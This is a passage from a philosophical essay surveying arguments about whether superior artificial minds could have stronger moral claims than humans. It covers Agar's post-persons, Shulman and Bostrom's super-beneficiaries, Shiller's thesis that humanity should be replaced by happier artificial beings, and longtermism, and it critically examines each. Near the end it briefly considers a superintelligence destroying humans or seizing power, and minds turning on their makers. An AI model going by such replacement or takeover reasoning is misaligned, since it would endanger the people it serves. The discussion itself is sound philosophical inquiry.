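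McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that simply having more of our capacities would not confer a higher status. But he points out that self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged from combinations of simpler capacities in animals, and that something equally new might emerge from ours. He suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that people have long believed sets them apart from animals, but that we may lack. He also suggests they might be able to experience someone else's feelings directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. It would be strange, though, if the ability to feel exactly what the farmers felt while being used entitled a mind to use them.

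McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing. But he thinks the idea that the only threshold lies just below us is "too congenial to be true", and suspects that it reflects self-interest or favouritism.

Agar is more confident. He uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in capacities raises a being's status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but larger ones may. A language school uses a weak threshold when it puts students whose Spanish varies in the same intermediate class, but moves a student up once her Spanish is good enough. Human equality would fit a weak threshold just as well as a strong one, because the differences between human beings might all be moderate.

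Agar says we should not expect to know what would give a being a higher moral status than persons have. If that status depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who really understood the reasoning could do it and would already have the status. He thinks we know of three levels so far: rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. He infers from these levels, and from the fact that practical reasoning can improve without limit, that there is probably a fourth above ours.

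Three examples are weak evidence for a trend, and a series can end. An infant cannot make contracts, a teenager can make some, and an adult can make any that are lawful. Nobody infers that a sufficiently clever adult would reach a fourth stage in which her contracts bound other people more tightly.

Agar adds that we should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But unlike the mathematicians, the successors might gain something from his agreement, such as his house. Nozick imagined visitors from another planet who go through all our stages of moral development in childhood, followed by fourteen more that they can't explain to us. They report that they can now see that we may be sacrificed for them. Nozick was unsure what to make of this, but he observed that a later stage can be a deterioration, as when people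 become senile after passing through all the earlier stages of life.

### Agar's case against creating them

Agar thinks beings of higher status are possible but concludes that creating them would be wrong. He assumes that these "post-persons", as he calls them, would never treat us unjustly, but he worries about what they could *justly* do to us.

Agar thinks an emergency could justify sacrificing some workers at a nuclear power plant to save a town. But we don't accept sacrificing people merely to obtain a large benefit, so doctors may not perform lethal experiments on patients, however much they would learn. We do accept such experiments on monkeys. If post-persons stood morally above us as we stand above monkeys, they could rightly sacrifice us for benefits too. Opportunities for benefits arise much more often than emergencies, and post-persons descended from human beings might find us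 ideal for medical research because we would be closely related to them.

Agar also doesn't expect post-persons to compensate us. Researchers use rhesus monkeys to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a sick monkey before a human patient. Since we have no duty to create post-persons, he thinks we should avoid even a moderate risk of doing so. On his view, if just and superior minds experimented on the residents of the valley, the residents could complain about the government that had built those minds but not about the experiments.

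In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but disputes this conclusion. He points out that monkeys are badly off partly because people mistreat them, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. So the right comparison is with a world in which people always treated monkeys as they should. Perhaps people in that world would owe monkeys enough compensation to leave them no worse off. Douglas is right that Agar can't assume they wouldn't.

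Douglas also argues that harms to ordinary people might be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer who can add human beings to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the new people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doubts that creating these people would clearly be wrong. He suggests that we might likewise have reason to create post-persons because their lives would be good, or to turn some existing people into post-persons because this could benefit them directly.

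The example is persuasive partly because we are the people who would otherwise not exist. Showing that the world would be better is also not enough, because a government has duties to the farmers that the god does not have to the animals. Turning willing people into post-persons avoids some of these difficulties, but those who refused would still be more vulnerable than before.

*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons. This objection would be serious if he were deciding how to divide things between two existing groups, but it is less serious because post-persons don't exist yet.

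### The utility monster

Successors could have stronger moral claims than ours if they would benefit more, even if no being has a higher moral status than a person. For example, a doctor has one dose of morphine left after an earthquake and two patients, one with severe burns and the other with a sprained ankle. The burned patient has the stronger claim because the dose would do her more good, although both patients have the same moral status.

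Nozick's "utility monster" is an extreme case. It gains so much more well-being from any sacrifice than others lose that utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everyone to it. The monster doesn't have to be intelligent or good, as long as it gains well-being very easily. Nozick thought this was a problem for utilitarianism.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that artificial minds might achieve something similar to one creature enjoying itself a million times more than the happiest human, hard as that is to picture. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". They focus on super-beneficiaries because super-patients are more controversial.

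Digital minds might have stronger moral claims than humans if they needed less energy or thought faster. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. A mind that thinks at a thousand times human speed could live through a thousand years of experience in one year.

Shulman and Bostrom also suspect that evolution limited our pleasures more than our pains. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal improves its reproductive prospects nearly as much, so evolution made the pain of burns more intense than the pleasure of eating. Engineers could perhaps design minds whose greatest pleasures were as intense as our worst pains.

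A computer can copy a digital mind quickly, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists this fast reproduction first among the ways digital minds could have stronger moral claims than ours. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one being whose claim is larger than ours with many beings whose claims are larger only when added together. The objection matters most to people who refuse to add up the claims of different beings. They might give priority to one mind in unbearable agony, but would not let a person die so that a billion minds could each have a slightly better afternoon.

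### Dividing a hundred units

Suppose there are 100 units of electricity that nobody owns yet. Each unit gives a human 1 unit of well-being and gives a digital mind 100, however much either already has. At first one woman shares the supply with one digital mind. Later the mind copies itself until there are 999 digital minds.

| Rule | Woman's well-being with one mind | Total | Woman's well-being with 999 minds | Total |
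|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total well-being | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Equal shares for all | 50 | 5,050 | 0.1 | 9,990.1 |
| Guarantee the woman 10 units | 10 | 9,010 | 10 | 9,010 |

A maximiser gives the woman nothing in either case. If equal rights mean equal shares, she gets a generous share while there is only one mind, but every copy reduces it. If she needs 5 units to stay alive, she dies under equal shares too once there are enough copies. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about a universal basic income. If digital minds could copy themselves and each copy had an equal claim, the payment would fall until humans couldn't live on it.

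A guaranteed share protects her from the copies and reduces the total by less than a tenth of its greatest possible value. She may be entitled to more than this share. If she already owned all 100 units, equal property rights would let her keep them, even though the total would then be only 100. Someone who believes in equal well-being would also favour her. If there were one mind, he would give her about 99 units, because the mind could match her well-being with less than one. Only someone who wants to maximise the total would treat benefiting more from each unit as a reason to receive more.

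Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A utilitarian who counts total well-being would find this split about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormous.

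The compromise depends on that growth. In the example, 0.01 percent of 100 units is a hundredth of a unit, so the woman starves. If the supply grew to ten million units, the same percentage would give her a thousand, ten times the entire original supply. Farmers who must leave the valley now would therefore gain little from the proposal unless somebody supports them until the growth happens.

The minds might also change the rules once they outnumbered us. Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on copying, and test them by asking which limits we would accept among humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, we would probably limit how many they made, or require them to show that they could support the children. We would also stop anyone from winning elections by cloning himself. Similar limits on digital minds need not be unfair.

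Shulman and Bostrom also discuss designing the minds to *want* human beings to keep their share. Many people object to shaping a child's desires by genetic engineering, but they reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences and might as well choose ones with good results. This could make the arrangement more stable, but it is weaker evidence that the arrangement is fair, since a government could equally design minds that loved being slaves.

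### Stronger claims and the right to use someone

A stronger claim to help does not make it permissible to use someone with a weaker claim. The doctor may give the last dose of morphine to the burned patient rather than the man with the sprained ankle. But the doctor may not cut skin from him to treat her burns, because his right to his own skin does not depend on how badly he needs morphine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes full moral status as mainly a very strong presumption against interfering with a being, for example by killing it or experimenting on it. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help the being. Because these protections are separate, successors could have stronger claims to our help without weakening the presumption against interfering with us.

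Tom Regan, an American philosopher who opposed all experiments on animals, accepted a similar view about dogs. He imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat with room for only four. Regan thought the dog should go overboard, because it would lose less by dying than any of the people would, but he denied that this made it permissible to experiment on dogs. Still, the dog in his example dies because its claim is weaker. If the new minds had more to lose by dying than we do, then by the same reasoning we should go overboard whenever there was not room for everyone.

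Political control is a different case, because adults already exclude children from it. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes the idea that far more capable beings might be entitled to replace our institutions with ones too complex for us to take part in. But most people think children have the same moral status as adults. Adults decide for children because they have better judgement, and must look after the children's interests when deciding. If better judgement also justified the successors in governing us, they would be something like our guardians, and guardians may not sacrifice their wards for gain.

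The case for taking people's resources is strongest if superior beings have stronger claims to help. If the new minds existed and would suffer terribly without power, the state might be justified in taxing the farmers to run them, as it taxes rich people to feed poor ones. It might also be justified in sending electricity to the minds first during a shortage, leaving the valley dark for a night. But the minds' claims to help would not justify taking the farmers' land to create them.

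## The argument for replacing humanity with happier artificial beings

Minds that nobody has built yet have no claim to anyone's help. There might still be a reason to build them, if future beings would have better lives as machines than as humans. Shiller thinks there is such a reason and that it supports arranging our own extinction. His argument appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017 and goes roughly like this:

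1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways we wish, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the faults that make human lives worse than they could be.
3. If we can make future generations much better off, and the cost to us is small by comparison, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep human beings alive could support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
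5. So once we can design such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave them the resources.

Shiller calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He mostly takes the claims about technology for granted. On human faults, he points out that evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they enjoyed it. So our joints ache, our minds slow down and we die. We also want things we can't have, act against our own interests and treat each other cruelly. He sees no need to pass these faults on to our successors.

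But it is harder for the engineers in the valley to verify that the new minds lack a fault than to design them without it, so they cannot rule out that the minds will turn against them. Shiller says there is something selfish about such fears. However, minds that would turn on their makers might also turn on each other, and then the project would fail by his own standard.

Shiller compares his principle to "procreative beneficence", which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Savulescu held that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. He was thinking of medical choices, such as which embryo to implant. Shiller extends the idea to artificial children and considers it irrelevant that they would be made of silicon. He also wants a principle that covers every later generation, because a lasting utopia would keep producing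 benefits.

Extending Savulescu's principle to artificial beings is a bigger step than it looks. Suppose a clinic tells a couple that a stranger's embryo has better prospects than any of theirs. Few people would say the couple must accept it, and the principle arguably doesn't require them to, since it compares the children *they* could have. Adoption shows that a child can be yours without sharing your genes, so people might come to regard artificial beings as their children, but until they do, the principle gives them little reason to choose one.

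### How humanity would end

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he does not want to bar anyone from having children. His principle applies only if humanity can dwindle in relative comfort. He says the last people need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the thesis. If everyone may go on having children, a few thousand families could be enough to prevent extinction by doing so. Those families would also need land that the successors could use more efficiently. If a government gave that land to the successors, the families would be unable to feed the children they were still allowed to have.

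People who badly want children might find going without them the greatest sacrifice of their lives. The Future Beneficence Principle covers only comparatively small sacrifices, so it may not apply to these people. Raising an artificial child might console them somewhat, but they would have to judge whether that was enough.

In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer greatly and artificial creatures could use their resources. This seems hard to reconcile with his suggestion elsewhere in the paper that the successors use some of the planet and the rest be returned to nature.

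### Imperfection, improvement and variety

Some people think imperfection makes our lives better. A climber, for example, would get little from reaching a summit just by wishing. Shiller grants that good lives need obstacles, but thinks it very unlikely that we face just the right ones. We don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. If some obstacles are good for us, including a limited lifespan, designers could build them into artificial creatures.

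Another objection is that medicine could improve human beings instead. Shiller replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. He adds that even perfect humans would need food, space and farmland. This last point changes the argument, because it would favor replacement even if human lives were as good as artificial ones, as long as humans used more resources. The reason to replace humans would then be that the same resources could support more successors, and not everyone thinks that larger numbers make an outcome better.

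Another objection appeals to the value of variety. We protect giant pandas even if their lives are less valuable than ours, so the successors' world might be better with some humans in it. Shiller answers that artificial communities could be far more varied than human ones, and that humanity has destroyed much natural variety. He also suggests that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to add variety. He thinks variety would at most justify keeping small communities of humans in "trivial numbers".

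Shiller allows that readers may take the argument as a *reductio*, rejecting at least one of its assumptions because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. A sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could know we had. She could also hold that nothing can replace what is valuable about human beings, or that we owe future generations very little. Shiller thinks doubt about artificial minds is reasonable, but warns that later discoveries might remove it. He calls it extreme to hold that we owe future generations very little.

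### Harming people who owe us their existence

Shiller's remark about unfairness is puzzling. If a human child in one of those small communities has a good life and would otherwise never have existed, it is unclear how anyone has treated her unfairly.

The same puzzle arises in ordinary politics. Suppose a country burns cheap coal for fifty years instead of paying for cleaner power. The policy affects where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or two, everyone alive is someone who would not have been born under the cleaner policy. One of them, Ana, has bad lungs and lives in a town that often floods, but she is glad to be alive. The coal has therefore not made her worse off than she would have been without it, and the same is true of everyone else in her generation. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made it famous.

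The problem is especially hard for person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Since burning the coal is worse for nobody in Ana's generation, these views seem to provide no objection on that generation's behalf. Most people still think that burning it was wrong. Shiller expresses this judgment in his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, according to which we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers that of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who will be in them.

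He argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose coal would leave present people with a well-being of 62 and future people with 40, while clean power would leave them with 60 and 80. Switching to coal looks like harming future people if we are used to clean power, while switching to clean power looks like benefiting them if we are used to coal. But the two possible outcomes are the same whichever we are used to.

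Shiller is suspicious of the objection that harming people is worse than merely allowing them to have worse lives. He thinks this distinction gets much of its appeal from the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it, and his principles are not about intentions. It also doesn't help to say that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it, because if our choice determines which group of people will exist, no particular person's well-being goes up or down.

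This is a strong argument against people who object to coal *only* because it leads to lower well-being. But perhaps whoever is alive in Ana's time has a right to air that we have not filled with soot, and some philosophers think an act can violate a person's rights even if she would not exist without it. On that view, Ana can complain about the coal, but a healthy woman of her generation could not complain that she exists instead of an even happier machine. We could then condemn the coal without accepting that each generation must make the next as happy as possible. Shiller might ask what good the right does Ana if she would never have lived had we respected it.

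He also argues that we would be paralysed if we counted only future harms. A dam might prevent floods for centuries but drown a few people when it breaks. If its benefits didn't count, we could never justify building it. He is right about the dam, but a benefit can make up for a harm without being a reason to act in its own right, a possibility McMahan has also discussed. The happiness a child will enjoy might justify exposing her to the ordinary pains of life without giving a couple a reason to have her.

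### Keep, replace or share

Suppose a hundred people live on an island with 100 units of resources for the next generation. A human child needs one unit and will have a well-being of 60. An artificial being needs half a unit and will have a well-being of 90. The islanders can continue as they are, devote everything to artificial beings, or divide the resources equally between children and artificial beings. If they choose replacement, they will go without children and pay for the project, which will lower their well-being from 60 to 55. If they share, those who most want children can have them, and the artificial beings will help look after everyone in old age, raising the islanders' well-being to 62. Different individuals will come into existence under each plan.

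| Plan | Islanders now | Next generation | Total | Average | Islanders' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humanity | 100 at 60 | 100 humans at 60 | 12,000 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Replace it | 100 at 55 | 200 artificial beings at 90 | 23,500 | About 78.3 | 5,500 |
| Share | 100 at 62 | 50 humans at 60, 100 artificial beings at 90 | 18,200 | 72.8 | 6,200 |

Replacement is best by total and by average. On a person-affecting view, the last column matters most, because the islanders are the only people who will exist whichever plan they choose. On that view, sharing is best and replacement is worst. But if few of the islanders wanted children and the artificial beings were delightful company, replacement might be best in that column too.

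Shiller presents a choice between continuing to fill the world with humans and giving the resources to better creatures, which makes it easy to overlook that the two could share. If the islanders had just ten human children and spent everything else on artificial beings, the next generation's total would be 16,800 instead of 18,000. Keeping humanity going would reduce the total by less than 7 percent. Artificial beings might also live on sunlight in deserts where nobody can farm, in which case they would compete less with humans for resources. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* includes artificial minds among those with whom we might share the future.

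Someone who cares only about total well-being will still object to the ten children, because the resources for each child could support two artificial beings with a combined well-being of 180. Shiller does not have to object, since he accepts that a token number of humans might remain. His disagreement with people who want humans to share the world with artificial beings is therefore partly about how many humans there should be.

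Judging outcomes by total well-being has a well-known drawback. If engineers could make 100,000 artificial beings from the island's resources, each with a well-being of only 1, the next generation's total would be 100,000. Parfit called a similar result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Eigenism* applies it to replacement by comparing a billion joyful humans with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. Shiller's thesis avoids this outcome because it requires the successors' lives to be significantly better than ours. But he leaves open whether we should produce as many well-off beings as possible or only ensure that those who exist do well. If only the quality of their lives matters, the efficiency of artificial beings is no advantage in itself.

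*Eigenism* resists replacement by giving most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. It evaluates new lives by their relation to what already exists, rather than by their number. This protects a village's only midwife better than an accordionist who has four better players around him, even though he also wants to live and have children.

### Making people happy and making happy people

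The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s and 1970s that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create happy people. Many philosophers accept a similar view, called the procreative asymmetry. It holds that there is a strong reason not to have a child who would live in constant agony, but that a child's future happiness alone gives nobody a reason to have her. Narveson's explanation is that someone suffers if we create the miserable child, whereas nobody misses out if we don't create the happy one.

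Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing having children to making promises. You should not make a promise that you will break, but you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, he thinks our reasons to care about people's well-being depend on their existing. In his view, we should ensure that anyone who exists does well, and we can fully achieve this by creating no one.

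If Narveson or Frick is right, a government that leaves the valley alone fails nobody, which undermines any argument that we should *add* the million minds because they would enjoy life. The asymmetry does less damage to Shiller's argument, because he assumes there will be a next generation and asks who should be in it. Similarly, you can think that nobody has to make promises and still think that someone who is going to make one should choose one she can keep.

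Combining the asymmetry with Shiller's principle has an odd result, though. Once artificial children were invented, it would be acceptable for a couple to have an artificial child or no child at all, but objectionable to have a human child, because they would be choosing a worse life over a better one. This suggests that the reason to choose the happier child is fairly weak, and that a couple's wish for a human child can outweigh it.

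People who want humanity to continue should also be careful about relying on the asymmetry. In any large human generation, some people will have miserable lives. If their misery counts against creating that generation and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, we should stop having children even if no successors are available. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by letting the happy lives make up for the miserable ones, just as the benefits of the dam make up for the drownings.

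Elizabeth Finneron-Burns assesses human extinction using contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy civilization and rational life, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatize them. She argues that only the pain, the deaths and the trauma count for a contractualist, because only existing people can reject a principle on their own behalf. So if everyone willingly stopped having children and nobody suffered for it, she would not call the resulting extinction wrong.

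Her view therefore seems to permit the peaceful ending that Shiller describes, but it doesn't support his claim that we *should* bring it about. Minds that are never built can't reject anything, so on her view they have no complaint. But living people who would despair at the end of humanity might reasonably reject a plan to end it.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that neither Finneron-Burns's theory nor Frick's excludes claims by possible people to be brought into existence. If possible people have such claims, it would be worse to leave the world empty. But possible artificial beings would presumably have them too, and on the island there are twice as many of them, with more happiness to lose. The objection is therefore stronger against extinction without successors than against replacement.

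Shiller cites Lenman (2002), who argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity disappears. This helps Shiller by making our extinction seem less terrible. However, if it doesn't matter impersonally whether there are ten more human generations or a thousand, it is unclear why a thousand artificial generations should matter more than ten. Shiller's hope that a utopia would go on producing benefits forever would then add little to his case. Lenman also thinks we can reasonably care about our species' survival for local and personal reasons, which Shiller's readers may share.

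Happiness may not be the only thing that matters. In the abstract of *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton notes that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. Yet extinction seems terrible if it prevents a utopia but not if it prevents a dystopia. If rational activity is what matters, successors who think and argue could continue it whether or not they are happier than we are.

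It may also depend on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, observes that philosophers use the word in many ways, without clear agreement. If it means all beings who can reason as we do, humanity could survive the death of every human being, though this would probably not reassure the people who would die.

### Whether the successors would feel anything

The argument assumes that artificial beings would be conscious. If they were not, the island's artificial generation would have no well-being, and nobody conscious would be left once the last islander died.

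Shiller gives a short argument that artificial minds could be conscious. If neurons control what we do, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then an artificial creature with the right structure could behave just as we do. We would then be under considerable pressure to think it had experiences like ours. He doesn't claim this settles the question.

Lavazza and Vilaça are more doubtful in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They discuss computationalism, the view that thought depends on the right pattern of computation and not on what carries it out. If this is true, an exact computational copy of a conscious mind would also be conscious, but they think we are a long way from being able to make one. In a familiar thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that do the same work. They think this is conceivable but may never be practical.

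Testing a machine for consciousness is also difficult. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing whether a machine thinks of itself as something more than its body and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça thought in 2024 that advanced chatbots could easily pass unless their training prevented it. People have written a great deal about souls and reincarnation, and a chatbot trained on that writing could pass by repeating it, without wondering about these things itself.

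The islanders could try to allow for their uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the artificial beings are conscious, and suppose that they count for nothing if they are not. Keeping humanity still gives a total of 12,000. Replacement gives an expected total of 5,500 + 18,000*p*, and sharing gives 9,200 + 9,000*p*. Keeping humanity is best if *p* is below about 31 percent, sharing is best if it is between about 31 and 41 percent, and replacement is best if it is higher.

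At 42 percent, however, the islanders would choose replacement even though it would probably leave the island without any feeling beings. People who want to avoid an irreversible disaster would demand far more certainty. The calculation also leaves out a reason to share the island. While conscious people remain, they can keep investigating whether their artificial neighbours feel anything, and change course if it turns out that the neighbours don't.

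### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça have a very different reason for wanting artificial successors. They think human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they ask how to save some of it if extinction becomes unavoidable. They imagine a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build successors unless people had prepared some in advance.

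Lavazza and Vilaça borrow an idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl plans to have a robot learn the girl's manner and take her place. Some robots could copy particular people, with memories stored as stories, pictures and sounds. Others would combine typical human traits. These robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would preserve part of what is valuable about us. The robots could treat each other well, and might eventually restart life from chemicals and help it evolve into conscious beings like us.

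There probably would not be enough robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to decide whether to favor the young or people with long experience, and whether to exclude criminals. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voting could settle such questions. They suggest leaving the decisions to a machine-learning system, perhaps after a democratic vote to do so. But somebody still has to choose the system's data and define a good successor, and people who disagree about values will disagree about that definition too.

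Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that we can do both. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much effort each should get. If we had to choose, prevention should probably come first, as smoke alarms should for a family that can't also afford fire insurance.

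One of the dangers is a superintelligent AI that tries to destroy us. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of artificial successors might be able to stop it. Erler points out that a network able to do this should also be able to save humanity, so we would not need it to replace us. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that the superintelligence might be a successor of sorts, since humans would have created and educated it. Erler thinks it is unlikely to be a satisfactory one, because it would probably be an unconscious tool pursuing its goal in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure.

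Erler's more basic objection concerns consciousness. He suspects that few of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or played the piano brilliantly. He doubts that a world of unconscious machines would have much value either, however good they became at science or chess. If he is right, Lavazza and Vilaça's insurance policy would benefit no one unless the robots managed to bring back conscious life. Erler suggests treating their argument as a case for developing *conscious* successors. In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça consider hybrids that would combine digital devices with lab-grown brain tissue.

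Judging from the reply by Lavazza and Vilaça, Walter Glannon raised similar doubts, asking whether value could emerge from such beings and whether they would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça respond partly by citing a 2024 study in which ChatGPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire and its choices in behavioural games closely resembled those of randomly chosen people. This is weak evidence about what the successors would be, because a novelist can fill in a questionnaire exactly as her villain would without the villain being real. Lavazza and Vilaça agree with Glannon that machine learning cannot guarantee successors much better than ourselves.

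In 2025 Émile Torres, who writes about the ethics of human extinction, cited Vilaça and Lavazza's original paper in a footnote objecting to "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) protests that he and Lavazza never argued for ending humanity or replacing it with superior beings, and had only asked what to do if extinction were imminent and irreversible. That fairly describes their main argument, which gives nobody a reason to stop having children or to clear a valley while humanity can still be saved. But one passage in the original paper considers a large project to replace people with conscious successors who would form a more just and less violent society, before setting the idea aside as technologically out of reach and ethically controversial.

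## Sacrificing present people for a very large future

Shiller's principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices from present people. The question of whether a good enough future could justify much larger ones is older than any question about artificial minds.

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), suggested reading history as if nature meant human beings to develop their reason fully by their own efforts. Nobody lives long enough to do this alone, so it takes many generations. Kant found it strange that the earlier generations seem to toil "only for the sake of the later", as if on a building that only the last generation will live in. But he thought this was unavoidable if a species whose members die is to perfect its abilities. The earlier generations pursue their own ends and help later people without meaning to, so nobody has sacrificed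 them.

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen was thinking of planners and revolutionaries when he wrote the opening dialogue of *From the Other Shore* (written 1847–1850). In it, a sceptic asks whether people alive today must be caryatids, the carved women who hold up a roof, supporting a floor for others to dance on one day. The sceptic calls an infinitely distant goal a trap, and says a goal should be closer and should at least give the worker his wages or some pleasure in the work. This is a good objection to a paradise that recedes as each generation approaches it, but a forty-year vaccination campaign is not a trap. The government could say the same of the valley project, which would take a generation.

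In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his brother Alyosha that he has not suffered merely to be manure for somebody else's future harmony. He means a religious harmony, in which the dead rise and everyone understands what the suffering was for. The victims would be there to enjoy it, but Ivan still rejects it because of what adults have done to children. He asks whether Alyosha would torture one small child to death to make humanity happy for ever, and Alyosha says he would not. Herzen's sceptic might accept wages as compensation, but Ivan would not accept any later happiness, even the child's own.

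In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls mentions both Kant's and Herzen's unease and calls such feelings natural but misplaced. Later people can benefit from earlier ones and cannot benefit them in return, which is a fact about time and not an injustice. But how much each generation has to save can be just or unjust. Rawls imagines people agreeing on a rate of saving without knowing which generation they belong to. He thinks that once a society has secure and just institutions, it need not go on accumulating wealth. On this view, present people have an obligation to later people, but it doesn't grow without limit just because there will be a great many of them.

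### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people a very large future might hold. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars (1 followed by 13 zeros). An advanced civilization might use each star to power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. That would be enough to simulate 10²⁵ people per star, or 10³⁸ in the whole supercluster. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means that 10³⁸ fewer people ever live.

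For readers who doubt that computers could support minds, Bostrom also imagined ten billion biological people around each star. Each second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. On a person-affecting view nobody suffers this loss, but a utilitarian who counts total well-being regards it as enormous.

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend "strong longtermism", the view that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effects on the far future. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. They also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which is how many people would live if humanity spent a million years on Earth with ten billion people per century.

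Suppose a government could sacrifice all eight billion people now alive in a project that might lead to 10²⁴ good lives. Otherwise, these people will live out their lives and nobody will come after them. The project has a one in a trillion chance of working, about the same as tossing forty heads in a row. One trillionth of 10²⁴ is 10¹², so the expected gain is a trillion lives, 125 times the number sacrificed. A utilitarian who maximizes expected total well-being, and counts all these lives as equally good, should go ahead, even though the project will almost certainly kill everyone and produce no successors.

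| Lives the project might produce | Chance of success at which it breaks even | Heads in a row with about the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 12,500 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 125 million | 27 |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 125 trillion | 47 |
| 10³⁸ | 1 in 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 93 |

### Safety before speed

Bostrom held that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If a civilization would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose about 1 percent of its lives, and raising the chance that it ever starts by one percentage point would gain about as many. He therefore simplified "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!" He did not conclude that we should hurry, or that anyone should sacrifice the living.

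By this reasoning, the engineers in the valley should keep testing for as long as it makes the minds appreciably safer, even for thousands of years. The town downstream would benefit, but only by luck. If its people died of diseases that the minds could have cured, their deaths would count for almost nothing compared with the future. And if killing a few hundred townspeople were the surest way to stop someone from sabotaging the tests, the same calculation would favour killing them.

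The intelligent life to be protected may also be non-human. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently curtail its potential. The simulated population he estimates is a million billion times larger at any one time than the biological one, so a utilitarian who thinks both are possible has a strong reason to want artificial minds to populate the future. Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" to include any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

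They think that if a superintelligence seized power and settled the galaxy, the value of the result would depend largely on the superintelligence's goals and on how well the beings under it lived. But if those beings lived well, a total utilitarian would regard the deaths of all eight billion humans as a tiny loss.

### Losses that nobody makes up

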